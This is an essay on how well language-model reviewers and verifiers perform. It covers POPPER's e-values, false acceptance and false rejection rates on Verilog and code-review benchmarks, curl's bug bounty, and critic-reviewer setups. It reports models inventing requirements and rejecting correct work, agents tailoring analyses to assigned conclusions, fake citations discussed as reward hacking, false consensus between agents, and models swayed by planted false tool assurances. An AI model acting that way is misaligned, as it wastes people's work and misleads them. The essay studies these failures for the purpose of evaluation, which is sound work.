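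1. A language model receives the hypothesis and a description of the available data, but not the data themselves. It states the null hypothesis, which is that the gene has no such effect, and derives something that should be true if the null hypothesis is. For example, people with rare variants of ZAP70 should be no different in immune traits that depend on interleukin-2.
2. Another call to a model judges whether this consequence really follows, and discards the test if it doesn't.
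3. A second agent writes and runs the code for the test and obtains a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value, a number that tends to be large when the null hypothesis is false, and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests.
5. If the product reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate that the user will tolerate, the system rejects the null hypothesis and declares the original one validated. Otherwise it designs another test, until it runs out of attempts.

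The conversion is e = κ × p^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, which fits the figures in Huang and colleagues' own example, it becomes

e = 0.5/√p.

Suppose the user will tolerate a 5 percent error rate, so the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20. The first test gives p = 0.01, which converts to an e-value of 0.5/√0.01 = 5. The second test also gives p = 0.01, so the product is 5 × 5 = 25 and the system stops. If the second p-value had been 0.5, its e-value would have been 0.71, the product would have fallen to about 3.5, and the system would have run a third test. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the product unchanged, and any higher p-value lowers it.

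If the null hypothesis is true, a well-behaved p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the e-value, 0.5/√p, averages exactly 1. Multiplying e-values is then like repeatedly staking all one's money on a fair game. Someone who starts with £1 has at most one chance in 20 of ever reaching £20, however she decides when to stop. The system can therefore compare its result with the threshold after each test and choose whether to continue. Doing the same with an ordinary p-value, and stopping once it fell below 0.05, would raise the error rate.

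This freedom makes the method cautious. A single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 to reach 20. The statistician Ronald Fisher's older method combines two p-values of 0.01 into one of about 0.001, whereas a product of 25 guarantees only 0.04 (1/25). But Fisher's method assumes that the tests are independent and that their number was fixed in advance.

Huang and colleagues show a run on the ZAP70 hypothesis with an error rate of 10 percent, and so a threshold of 10.

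| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does ZAP70's activity rise and fall with that of the pathway's genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do variants that change ZAP70's activity also change the pathway's? | Test failed to run | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do rare variants of ZAP70 go with immune traits linked to interleukin-2? | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

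(The published total comes out only if the failed test counts as 0.5, the same as a p-value of 1.)

### Error rates, and a comparison with biologists

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 published findings from six fields, including sociology and economics, and on two sets of hypotheses about genes that regulate immune signals. To get false hypotheses, they shuffled the data columns so that any remaining relationship was due to chance. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the target error rate was 10 percent. Each table cell gives the result for the six fields first, then for the two gene sets.

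| Version | False hypotheses accepted (%) | True hypotheses confirmed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10, 8, 9 | 64, 58, 59 |
| Without the relevance check | 13, 34, 30 | 61, 90, 72 |
| With Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31, 26, 17 | 74, 80, 65 |

POPPER kept close to its target, but in doing so left around two fifths of the true hypotheses unconfirmed. Without the relevance check (second row), the system accepted about a third of the false gene hypotheses because it counted results that were irrelevant to them.

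The mathematical guarantee also depends on the model running its tests properly. With a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the system accepted 78 percent of the false hypotheses in one gene set. Misread p-values were the most common cause of failure overall, accounting for 36 percent of failures.

Shuffled data make a fairly easy test. In real data, false hypotheses often look true because a third factor affects both quantities under study, and shuffling removes that pattern along with every other. The 10 percent rate therefore reflects chance and some of the model's mistakes, but not misleading data, and the rate for false hypotheses tested on real data could be much higher.

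Nine computational biologists, all with doctorates or working towards them, tried the same task on one of the gene sets. Their error rate and their success with true hypotheses were not significantly different from POPPER's, but with nine people only a large difference would have shown up. The difference in speed was clearer, with POPPER finishing 9.7 times faster and running 2.5 times as many statistical tests.

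### Whether POPPER falsifies anything

Popper wanted scientists to try to refute the theory they were proposing, but POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis. When it succeeds, the researcher's hypothesis gains support, but it can never reject that hypothesis. In the ZAP70 run, the first test found no sign of the binding one might expect if the gene mattered, and this only halved the total. If every test had come out that way, the verdict would have been "not validated", which is also the verdict for a true hypothesis with too little data.

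The predictions are also weak by Popper's standard. "ZAP70 has some connection with interleukin-2" rules out about as little as "starlight bends by some amount". The psychologist Paul Meehl complained in 1967 that much of his field tested predictions like these. Almost everything in psychology correlates slightly with everything else, so a prediction of "some difference" will come true for most theories, given enough data.

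The second test in the ZAP70 run may be an example. Tissues with many immune cells would probably show high activity in both ZAP70 and the interleukin-2 pathway, even if neither affected the other. In that case "no correlation" does not follow from "no regulation", and rejecting the first is little evidence against the second. Huang and colleagues recognise the general problem. When three of them rated 90 proposed tests, they judged that 77 percent followed strongly from the null hypothesis, while the automatic check passed 85 percent.

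POPPER fits Mayo's idea of a severe test better. If its assumptions hold, a false hypothesis would have failed to reach the threshold at least 90 percent of the time, so reaching it is evidence for the hypothesis. To try to refute the researcher's hypothesis itself, one could make it the claim to reject, stated as something like "switching off ZAP70 lowers interleukin-2 production by at least 20 percent". A precise experiment that found almost no change would then count heavily against it. The e-values would work the same way, but the researcher would first have to say how large an effect she is claiming.

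### Judging agents' research by attempts to refute it

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) want an agent's research to be taken seriously only after attempts to refute it. They worry about studies that analyse existing data without a new experiment, because an agent can produce these with almost no effort, trying one defensible choice after another until a result looks publishable. When an agent writes software, running the program exposes many of its mistakes, but running another analysis of the same data may only add another plausible explanation.

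Two agents analyzed the same American health survey from 2017 and 2018. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other was told to find no connection. Both had to use methods that an epidemiologist could defend, and each reached the conclusion it was assigned.

| For each extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D | Change in depression score | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
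|---|---|---|---|
| Agent told to find a connection | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | 0.0006 |
| Agent told to find none | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | 0.86 |

(Fa and Culjak give the second result per 1 nmol/L; the table multiplies it by ten.)

When put on the same scale, the two results conflict less than they seem to. The first agent's estimate lies inside the second agent's interval, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule it out. The effect is also tiny on a depression score that runs from 0 to 27. The agents differed most in the conclusions they drew, and a reviewer who compared the intervals would have noticed this.

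Fa and Culjak propose that every such claim should come with a record of serious attempts to refute it. The agent that did the analysis should also suggest other explanations and run the checks most likely to expose an error, such as a hidden common cause or a biased sample. They say journals should require an analysis that others can run, and encourage reviewers to have an agent try to refute the main claim. Fa and Culjak argue that scientists have always known they ought to do this, but it took time they could spend on the next paper. If agents can do analysis with almost no human effort, they can attempt refutations just as easily, so there is less excuse for leaving them out.

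The argument about cost is good, but the vitamin D example also counts against the proposal. The second agent was in effect a critic told to make a finding disappear, and it did so with defensible methods. A critic that can try unlimited analyses will eventually find one in which a true effect is no longer significant. So the critic should preregister its checks, as an author would, and show that each was precise enough to detect the effect if it existed.

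More analysis also can't replace an experiment. Fa and Culjak make this point about POPPER. They praise it for showing that agents can test claims as well as promote them, but it has so far worked only on existing databases. They would treat an agent's findings in the empirical sciences as hypotheses until someone has run an experiment, however many attempts at refutation those findings have survived.

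## Measuring missed faults and invented faults

A reviewer that rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of faulty programs. Testing only sound programs would likewise favor a reviewer that accepts everything. Anyone evaluating a reviewer therefore has to test it on both faulty and sound work and report two figures: the false acceptance rate, which is the share of faulty items it accepts, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of sound items it rejects.

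A single accuracy figure can hide both missed faults and invented faults. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to check whether citations are real. The system agreed with human labels on 48 of 50 citations, or 96 percent. But 44 were real, so a program that always answered "real" would have scored 88 percent, and with so few fabricated citations the difference could be chance. In a later check of 73 fabricated citations, the system caught 78 percent, while a program that always answered "real" would have caught none.

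### A test with matched pairs

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested reviewers on Verilog, a language engineers use to describe chip circuits. The test has 114 designs, each with a specification, a correct module (a self-contained block of the circuit) and a buggy one. In 97 of the pairs, the bug is a mistake a language model made while writing the module. Engineers planted the other 17 bugs by hand. Mahmud simulated every module to confirm that the correct ones passed their tests and the buggy ones failed. The reviewer sees the specification and one of the two modules, cannot run anything, and must answer "correct" or "buggy" or abstain.

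| Reviewer | Buggy modules accepted (%) | Correct modules rejected (%) | Both modules of a pair judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, extended thinking | 2.6 | 1.8 | 94.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 94.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9 | 5.3 | 93.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 13.2 | 86.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 11.4 | 87.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.8 | 14.9 | 84.2 |
| o4-mini | 2.6 | 15.8 | 82.5 |
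| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 28.9 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | 58.8 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

Together, the 12 models rejected 325 correct modules and missed 59 bugs. Llama alone missed 30 bugs, and the other eleven together rejected nearly ten correct modules for every bug they missed. The last four models in the table made 219 of the 325 false rejections. Mahmud's conclusion that models "routinely reject" correct designs is true of those four and of GPT-5.4, but Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected only two.

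In some of the false rejections, the model misapplied a rule of the language, for example by claiming that a multiplication would lose its upper digits when it would not. In others, it invented a requirement about timing or resets, or treated a legal construct as an error. All 12 models rejected one module that was labeled correct but whose output differs from the specification for one input. So 12 of the 325 false rejections, including one of Claude Haiku 5.5's two, were arguably right.

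Mahmud also found six "buggy" modules that failed only because of how the simulator handles time, and removed them before calculating these results. Including them would have raised the number of missed bugs from 59 to 118.

### Artificial bugs, reasons and repeated votes

Changing one operator in a correct program is easier than collecting real bugs, and many tests of reviewers use artificial bugs made this way. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had both a real bug and an artificial one. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones, so a reviewer's score on artificial bugs is probably too high. A swapped operator may be easier to spot because the surrounding code was written for the original operator, whereas the code around a model's own mistake is consistent with it, though the study didn't test this.

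The original instructions required the verdict before the reason. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so unless it has reasoned beforehand, a verdict that comes first can't benefit from the explanation that follows. In 15 responses, the explanation contradicted the verdict. Gemma, for example, passed a module and then wrote, "The implementation is buggy." Mahmud tried asking for the reason first and instructing the model to trace the circuit step by step.

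| Number of modules, out of 114 | False rejections, verdict first | False rejections, reason first | Missed bugs, verdict first | Missed bugs, reason first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67 | 22 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61 | 21 | 3 | 16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 18 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47 | 33 | 30 | 41 |

For the first three models, changing the order alone raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Adding only the instruction to trace the circuit, with the verdict still first, lowered it by 1 point, and making both changes raised it by 13. But three of the four models in the table also missed more bugs, so the changes partly made them more willing to accept. The models that already reasoned at length changed little.

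Asking the same model several times didn't help. Mahmud took a majority of five answers from each of three models, and accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. All five answers agreed on about 93 percent of the modules. GPT-5.4 was wrong all five times on 28 of the 228 modules, so voting among its answers couldn't correct those. A vote among three different models did about as well as the best single model.

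A reviewer can also reject a buggy module for a reason unrelated to the bug. Two models judged the explanations behind all 1,309 correct detections, a third settled their disagreements, and a person checked the explanations the models had marked as false. About 94 percent of the explanations identified the real defect. Llama called 74 percent of the buggy modules buggy but correctly explained the fault in only 41 percent of them. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rejected a module whose reset worked the wrong way, but they objected to a legal construct and never mentioned the reset. Both rejections would still count as correct detections in the test, even though an engineer who followed the models' advice would have changed the wrong line.

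### When bugs are rare

Half of the modules in this test are buggy, far more than most engineers would expect in their own work. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 modules and 50 are buggy. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 5.5 both missed 3.5 percent of the bugs in the test, so each should catch about 48 of the 50. They differ in how many of the 950 correct modules they reject.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
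|---|---|---|
| Buggy modules rejected | 48 | 48 |
| Correct modules rejected | 275 | 17 |
| All rejections | 323 | 65 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 15% | 74% |
| Buggy modules among those accepted | 2 of 677 | 2 of 935 |

In general, if b is the share of modules that are buggy, m the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate, then the share of rejections that are right is

b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)r].

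With b at one half, as in the test, 77 percent of GPT-5.4's rejections would be right. The figure falls to 15 percent only because the same reviewer has many more correct modules to reject by mistake. An engineer who finds that six out of seven warnings are false will probably stop reading them.

GPT-5.4's acceptances are still useful. A module has a 5 percent chance of being buggy before the review and about a 0.3 percent chance after GPT-5.4 accepts it. A team could give the accepted modules no further attention and spend its time on the other 323.

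The 74 percent figure is very uncertain because it depends on just two false rejections in 114. That result is compatible with a true false rejection rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 6.2 percent. The share of rejections that are right would be 96 percent at the low end of that range and 45 percent at the high end. A team that expects few bugs needs a large sample of correct work to measure a low false rejection rate.

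The same arithmetic shows whether asking for reasons first is worth the extra missed bugs. With GPT-4.1 mini, asking for reasons first would prevent about 333 false rejections in these 1,000 modules and let through about 6 more bugs. That is worthwhile if each false alarm wastes ten minutes and each missed bug wastes a day, but not if a bug ends up in a finished chip.

### Mistakes in the answer key

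These rates are only as accurate as the labels used to calculate them. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five older models short Python programs and asked for a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and a corrected program. On average, the models rejected 42 percent of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 61 percent when they also had to explain and fix. The most common reason, given in 48 percent of the false rejections with explanations, was a general claim that the logic was wrong, often without a testable example. Another 14 percent cited a requirement that wasn't in the task.

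In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models and added Java programs. One of the original collections came with tests that the code defined but never called, so every program that loaded had passed. Farrag excluded programs whose labels failed a check against better tests, but still found real defects in 79 of the 424 remaining programs labelled correct. Many of the 79 failed only on unusual inputs, such as very large numbers.

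| False rejections (%) | Verdict only | Explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| After the first check of the labels | 10.6 | 16.0 |
| After correcting the remaining labels | 3.7 | 5.9 |

So many of the faults that looked invented were real. The corrected rates may be slightly too low, since Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected. Asking for an explanation and a fix still caused some extra false rejections, but far fewer than in the original study. Farrag estimates that for 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, this request would add two false rejections and produce about nine repairs that pass the tests. Most developers would probably accept that trade-off.

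### Judges that accept too much

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite of what Mahmud found. Models wrote comments to help high-school students fix 366 faulty programs. Human experts marked the comments from six of these models as valid or invalid, and 14 models judged the same comments. Most of the judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid comments but typically caught less than 25 percent of the invalid ones. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5 percent of the comments were invalid.

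If a judge with exactly these rates reviews 1,000 comments, 75 of them invalid, it passes 888 valid comments and 56 invalid ones. This means 6 percent of the comments it passes are invalid, only slightly less than the original 7.5 percent. It also rejects 37 valid comments and 19 invalid ones, so although it rejects few comments, two thirds of its rejections are wrong.

Voting helped a little. A majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19 percent of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges objected caught 31 percent and still passed 95.5 percent of the valid ones. About a quarter of the invalid comments got past every judge.

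The studies differ in many ways that could explain why reviewers were so harsh on hardware and so lenient on comments. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, but some explanations fit the details better than others.

The choice of models can't be the main reason, because GPT-4.1 took part in both studies and behaved very differently in each. It accepted 2 percent of the buggy modules and rejected 59 percent of the correct ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest judge of comments, catching 53.5 percent of the invalid ones and passing 83.8 percent of the valid ones. GPT-4.1 must therefore have passed at least 46 percent of the invalid comments and rejected at most 16 percent of the valid ones. Models do also differ on the same task. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), the share of a judge's errors that were too lenient ranged from 39 percent for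 GPT-5.6 Terra to 97 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The source of the faults may explain a small part. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models and found that the better a model was at solving problems, the more likely it was to accept wrong answers from itself or its own model family. Most of the hardware bugs came from Qwen models, and no Qwen model reviewed them, whereas the judges of comments sometimes judged comments from their own family. However, only 19 of the 84 pairings of judge and author in the study of comments were within a family, so most of the missed comments must have come from other families.

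The instructions differed too. Mahmud warned reviewers not to assume that code is right because it is syntactically valid. Jain and colleagues included one worked example of a valid comment. Examples can shift a judge's threshold. In *UDHRBench* (2026), where models judged whether answers violated human rights, a model called Fanar missed at least 14 violations for every false alarm when given no examples, and about five when given some. The older models in Jin and Chen's study also changed a good deal with the prompt, and most of the models that judged comments are from a similar generation. So the instructions could matter here, but nobody has tried swapping them.

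The task itself seems the most likely explanation, though this is conjecture. The hardware reviewer gets a specification and looks for places where the module departs from it. The judge of comments gets a plausible statement, which the prompt attributes to a teaching assistant, together with the assistant's corrected program. It may be easier to accept such a statement than to work out why it is wrong. *OSReward* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Models that judged whether software agents had completed tasks on a computer made three false acceptances for every false rejection, and they relied much more on the agent's account than on the screenshots.

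One could test this by showing the same models the same modules with and without a note saying that the module is correct.

### Trusting another tool's report

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) ran a similar experiment on security reviews. They gave models C and C++ functions from before and after programmers had fixed a security fault, along with notes from an analysis tool, and asked whether each function was vulnerable. They had falsified some of the notes, giving either a false assurance that a missing safety check was present or a false alarm that a check in the repaired function was missing.

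The model deepseek-chat found 75 percent of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64 percent when given false assurances about the same operations. The drop was 19 points for two other models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms instead raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on the repaired functions from 67 to 79 percent, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. In its answers, it disputed 80 percent of the false alarms but only 28 percent of the false assurances.

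Liu and Gao then wrote down their prediction and tested seven more models. Six followed false assurances more than false alarms. The exception, Kimi K2.6, called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes.

The difference might arise because it is harder to show that a check is absent than to find one that is present. But when asked separately whether each note was true, deepseek-chat refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms. It could usually detect a false assurance, but mostly hadn't tried to during the review. It also wrongly rejected 45 percent of the tool's true warnings, so a separate verification step can dismiss real faults.

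Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the first set of functions. On new functions, the gain was much smaller and could have been chance. Using a separate call to check the notes worked better. It checked each note, then showed the reviewer which ones the code contradicted. In a test on new functions, with the hypothesis fixed beforehand, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54 to 66 percent. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not significant.

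Because Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves, we can't use their results to estimate how often real tools give false assurances. Still, if someone tells a reviewer of the engineer's `lowest_price` function that an earlier step removes free gifts from the basket, the reviewer may never try a price of 0, the one price that breaks the function. Statements like this belong on the list of claims to check.

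### When a false rejection spoils a right answer

A false rejection wastes the time of a person who reads it, and a model that acts on it can turn sound work into faulty work. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempt 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and it got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution without seeing the correct answer. After a rejection, the first model read the criticism and could revise its solution once.

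| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected, of 48 | Right answers rejected, of 52 | Answers repaired | Answers spoiled | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52 |
| The same model | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

The model caught the most errors when it reviewed its own work, but it also rejected 18 of its right answers, or 35 percent. In one case, it correctly answered 17, then changed its answer to 7 after the reviewer argued that the solution had overcounted. The model changed a right answer in only three cases and kept its answer after the other 15 false rejections. If it had changed all 18, it would have finished with 43 right answers, fewer than with no reviewer.

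This was a small pilot in which one model solved the problems, and the difference between 58 and 64 could be chance. The difference in false rejections is much clearer, since gpt-oss-20b rejected only one right answer, which the self-reviewer had rejected too. Lu and colleagues found that strong models were lenient towards their own answers, which doesn't fit well with the self-reviewer's harshness here, so it is hard to predict which way a model will err when it reviews itself.

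Corrected programs carry the same risk. In Farrag's experiment, 121 false rejections included a proposed fix, counting only programs that still counted as correct after the second check. Of those fixes, 35 failed the tests or didn't run. Where tests exist, keeping the original program unless the new version passes them would prevent most of this damage. Letting the author ignore the reviewer is a cruder protection. In Tanveer's pilot, it saved 15 right answers but also left 9 wrong ones unchanged.

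## Checking each objection before it counts

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. From April 2019, its developers paid people who reported real security flaws. They confirmed 87 flaws and paid out more than $100,000, then ended the scheme on January 31, 2026, largely because bad reports, many of them written with AI, were using up their time. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, explains the decision in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). In earlier years, over 15 percent of reports had described a real vulnerability. From the start of 2025, fewer than 5 percent did.

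Stenberg wrote in July 2025 that each report occupied three or four members of the security team for between half an hour and three hours each. If three people spend half an hour each on every report, the team spends 10 person-hours per real vulnerability when 15 percent of reports are right, and 30 when 5 percent are. The team can dismiss the worst reports in minutes, but a long, well-argued report of a flaw that doesn't exist takes much longer, and language models are good at writing those.

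AI was only part of the cause. In mid-2025 Stenberg classed about 20 percent of submissions as AI "slop". He also blamed careless people and reporters who tried to turn any oddity into a critical flaw. Reports to similar schemes, such as those for Ruby and Node, had not increased in the same way.

According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), slop was no longer a problem by April 2026, and 15 to 16 percent of reports were again real vulnerabilities, although almost every reporter now used AI. The models had improved within a few months of curl removing the reward, so it is hard to know which change mattered more. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and in *The pressure* Stenberg describes spending almost all his days on them. The team accepted no reports in July 2026. Since October 26 it has asked people to report less serious flaws in public, where anyone can help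 assess them, as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*.

Precision also depends on what an objection claims. In its first five and a half years, curl's reward scheme received 477 reports. By Stenberg's count, 73 of them described real vulnerabilities and another 92 described ordinary bugs. So about 35 percent of the reports described a problem to fix, but only 15 percent described one correctly classified as a vulnerability.

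### A second opinion

The easiest way to check an objection is to ask another copy of the same model about it. Eric Qiu and Joyce Gill tested several versions of this in *Adversarial Review*, a 2026 paper unrelated to the developer's prompt of the same name. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role. In one test, the model wrote programs for 105 contest problems and could revise them after a review. In another, it reviewed 100 real code changes, and a second model compared its comments with those of the human reviewers.

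The score for the reviews is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if precision (P) and recall (R) are both high.

| Arrangement | Agents, including the author | Problems solved | F1 of the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | – |
| The author reviews its own code | 1 | 77% | – |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 0.495 |
| Two separate reviewers | 3 | 75% | 0.503 |
| Three reviewers, and a fourth who combines their reports | 5 | 82% | 0.501 |
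| A reviewer and a critic | 3 | 87% | 0.457 |
| A reviewer and a critic who must cite evidence | 3 | – | 0.533 |

Adding one or two ordinary reviewers made no difference to the programs, but adding a critic did. The critic reads the review, says which of the faults are real and names any that the reviewer missed. The reviewer replies, and the two continue until they agree or reach five rounds. The author then edits the program, and a new review begins.

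The ten-point gain over a single reviewer amounts to about ten problems, and the critic may not account for all of it. The author revised its program once when it had one or two reviewers, but with a critic it could revise again after each new review, so it also had more attempts at a correct program.

### How agents reach false consensus

The same pair of agents produced the worst reviews of the real code changes. Qiu and Gill found two patterns in what had gone wrong.

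In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three vague worries. The critic agreed with all of them and added another, and the judging model marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In the other case, the reviewer approved the code and the critic correctly objected. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review left out the real bug.

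Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. The exchange ends when the two agents agree, and agreeing takes less work than finding out who is right. Critics who object only because they were told to may also give up easily, as appointed devil's advocates often do. Readers of the final review will probably mistake it for two independent opinions.

A critic's agreement is weak evidence that an objection is right if the critic nearly always agrees. Suppose a critic endorses 95 percent of the real faults that a reviewer reports and 80 percent of the invented ones. Its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the chance that an objection is right from 50 percent to 54 percent. If the critic endorsed only 20 percent of the invented faults, its endorsement would raise that chance to 83 percent.

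Qiu and Gill remedied this by limiting the critic to three responses: agree, disagree while citing code that contradicts the reported fault, or raise a concern without citing such code. If the critic cited code, the reviewer had to revise the objection accordingly. If it only raised a concern, the reviewer had to find code that either confirmed or refuted the fault, and drop the objection if the fault was refuted. A confident tone no longer decided the outcome, and F1 rose from the lowest of the group to the highest.

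However, they wrote the new rules after studying failures on the same 100 changes, so the rules may score somewhat lower than 0.533 on new changes. The scoring also counts a correct comment as wrong if no human reviewer made it.

In a further test on 500 real repair tasks, the reviewer and critic raised the share solved from 71.6 to 75.2 percent, using about 4.5 times as much text. One failure, on a task to add an option to a function that writes tables, shows how an unchecked objection does damage. Without a review, the model's 24-line solution passed the hidden tests. With a review, the reviewer raised the possibility that a user might call a related function separately, the critic did not reject the concern, and the author rewrote code that had drawn no complaint, producing a version that failed.

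### A reviewer with a fresh context

When a model reviews its work in the same conversation that produced it, it can see all its earlier reasons for thinking the work is right. Starting a new conversation removes them. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including programs, tutorials and scripts for talks, each with five planted errors. The same model then looked for the errors in four ways.

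| How the model reviewed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, once | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New conversation, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, a second time | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh reviewer beat a second review in the old conversation (p = 0.004). It did not clearly beat a single review there (p = 0.26), although people still cite the experiment for that result. The first version of the paper reported an advantage with p = 0.008, but that test covered only the first of three runs. Song later found that most of one run's recorded results appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, and excluded that run because nobody could confirm that a model had produced them. Excluding it seems right, but the conclusion depends on that decision, because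 the fresh reviewer's advantage would be statistically significant with the run included (p = 0.043).

There is other evidence that models treat their own work differently. Song cites Tsui's study of 14 open models. The models often failed to correct mistakes in their own answers but corrected identical mistakes when they came from someone else.

A fresh start can also remove information the reviewer needs. The engineer at the online shop claimed that `lowest_price` works for baskets with no negative prices. A reviewer who sees only the function can't know about that condition, and may report its handling of negative prices as a fault. It therefore seems best to give the reviewer checking an objection the code, the claim with its conditions and the objection, but not the argument that persuaded the first reviewer. No experiment here tested exactly that combination.

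### A reviewer from another model family

Fresh copies of one model still have the same training, so they may all make the same mistake. Suppose a reviewer endorses 90 percent of real faults and 30 percent of invented ones, so its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 3. If an objection starts with a 20 percent chance of being right, one endorsement raises that to 43 percent. If ten reviewers endorse it and their errors are independent, the combined ratio is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and the objection is almost certainly right. If the ten always make the same errors, the chance stays at 43 percent.

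Different models are closer to the second case than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one collection of results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, whereas a third would be expected if they chose at random among three wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, so replacing both reviewers with better ones may make each more reliable but their agreement less informative.

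Buying models from two companies doesn't guarantee independence either. Kim and colleagues found one model from Google and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a connection.

Other question sets gave similar results. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 questions, each of which had nine wrong answers, and on some of these they all chose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, and that a vote among 15 models did worse than the best model alone. All these questions had a short list of answers, one of which may be especially tempting. A reviewer writing an objection has far more ways to be wrong, so the figures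 probably overstate how often two reviewers would invent the same fault.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) measured the overlap in a review task, using the same 30 pieces of work and their 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 together found 42.7 percent of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent, a statistically significant difference. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and weaker model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, even though it came from a different company.

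The experiment also counted errors that either reviewer found. That is the right measure for someone who wants to miss fewer errors, but combining two lists also combines their false objections. To check objections, the second model has to judge the first one's list, and most of the evidence on this comes from a single project.

### Refute-or-Promote

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month-long search for flaws in widely used software and in the official definition of the C++ programming language. Several agents first searched different parts of the target, each with different background material. Every suspected flaw then went through four stages.

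| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | One agent argues that the flaw is real. Two others try to refute it, having seen the claim but not the argument for it. |
| B | Two agents argue for the flaw and three against it. Some know its history, and others start fresh. |
| C | An agent runs a test to see whether the flaw occurs, and others challenge how serious it is. |
| D | A model from another family criticises the claim from a short summary. |

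Of about 171 suspected flaws, the process rejected about 135, or 79 percent. Agarwal estimates that stage A removed 63 percent of the suspected flaws and stage B removed 42 percent of the rest. The results included four vulnerabilities that received official identification numbers and a correction to the C++ standard that the responsible committee accepted. Challenges to severity also lowered the rating in eight of nine cases.

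Outside maintainers and committees accepted many of the suspected flaws that survived checking, which they would have been much less likely to do if the survivors were a random selection. This is better evidence that the rejections were right than the 79 percent rejection rate, which a process that rejected flaws at random could also have. Nobody checked all the rejected flaws, so the number of real ones among them is unknown.

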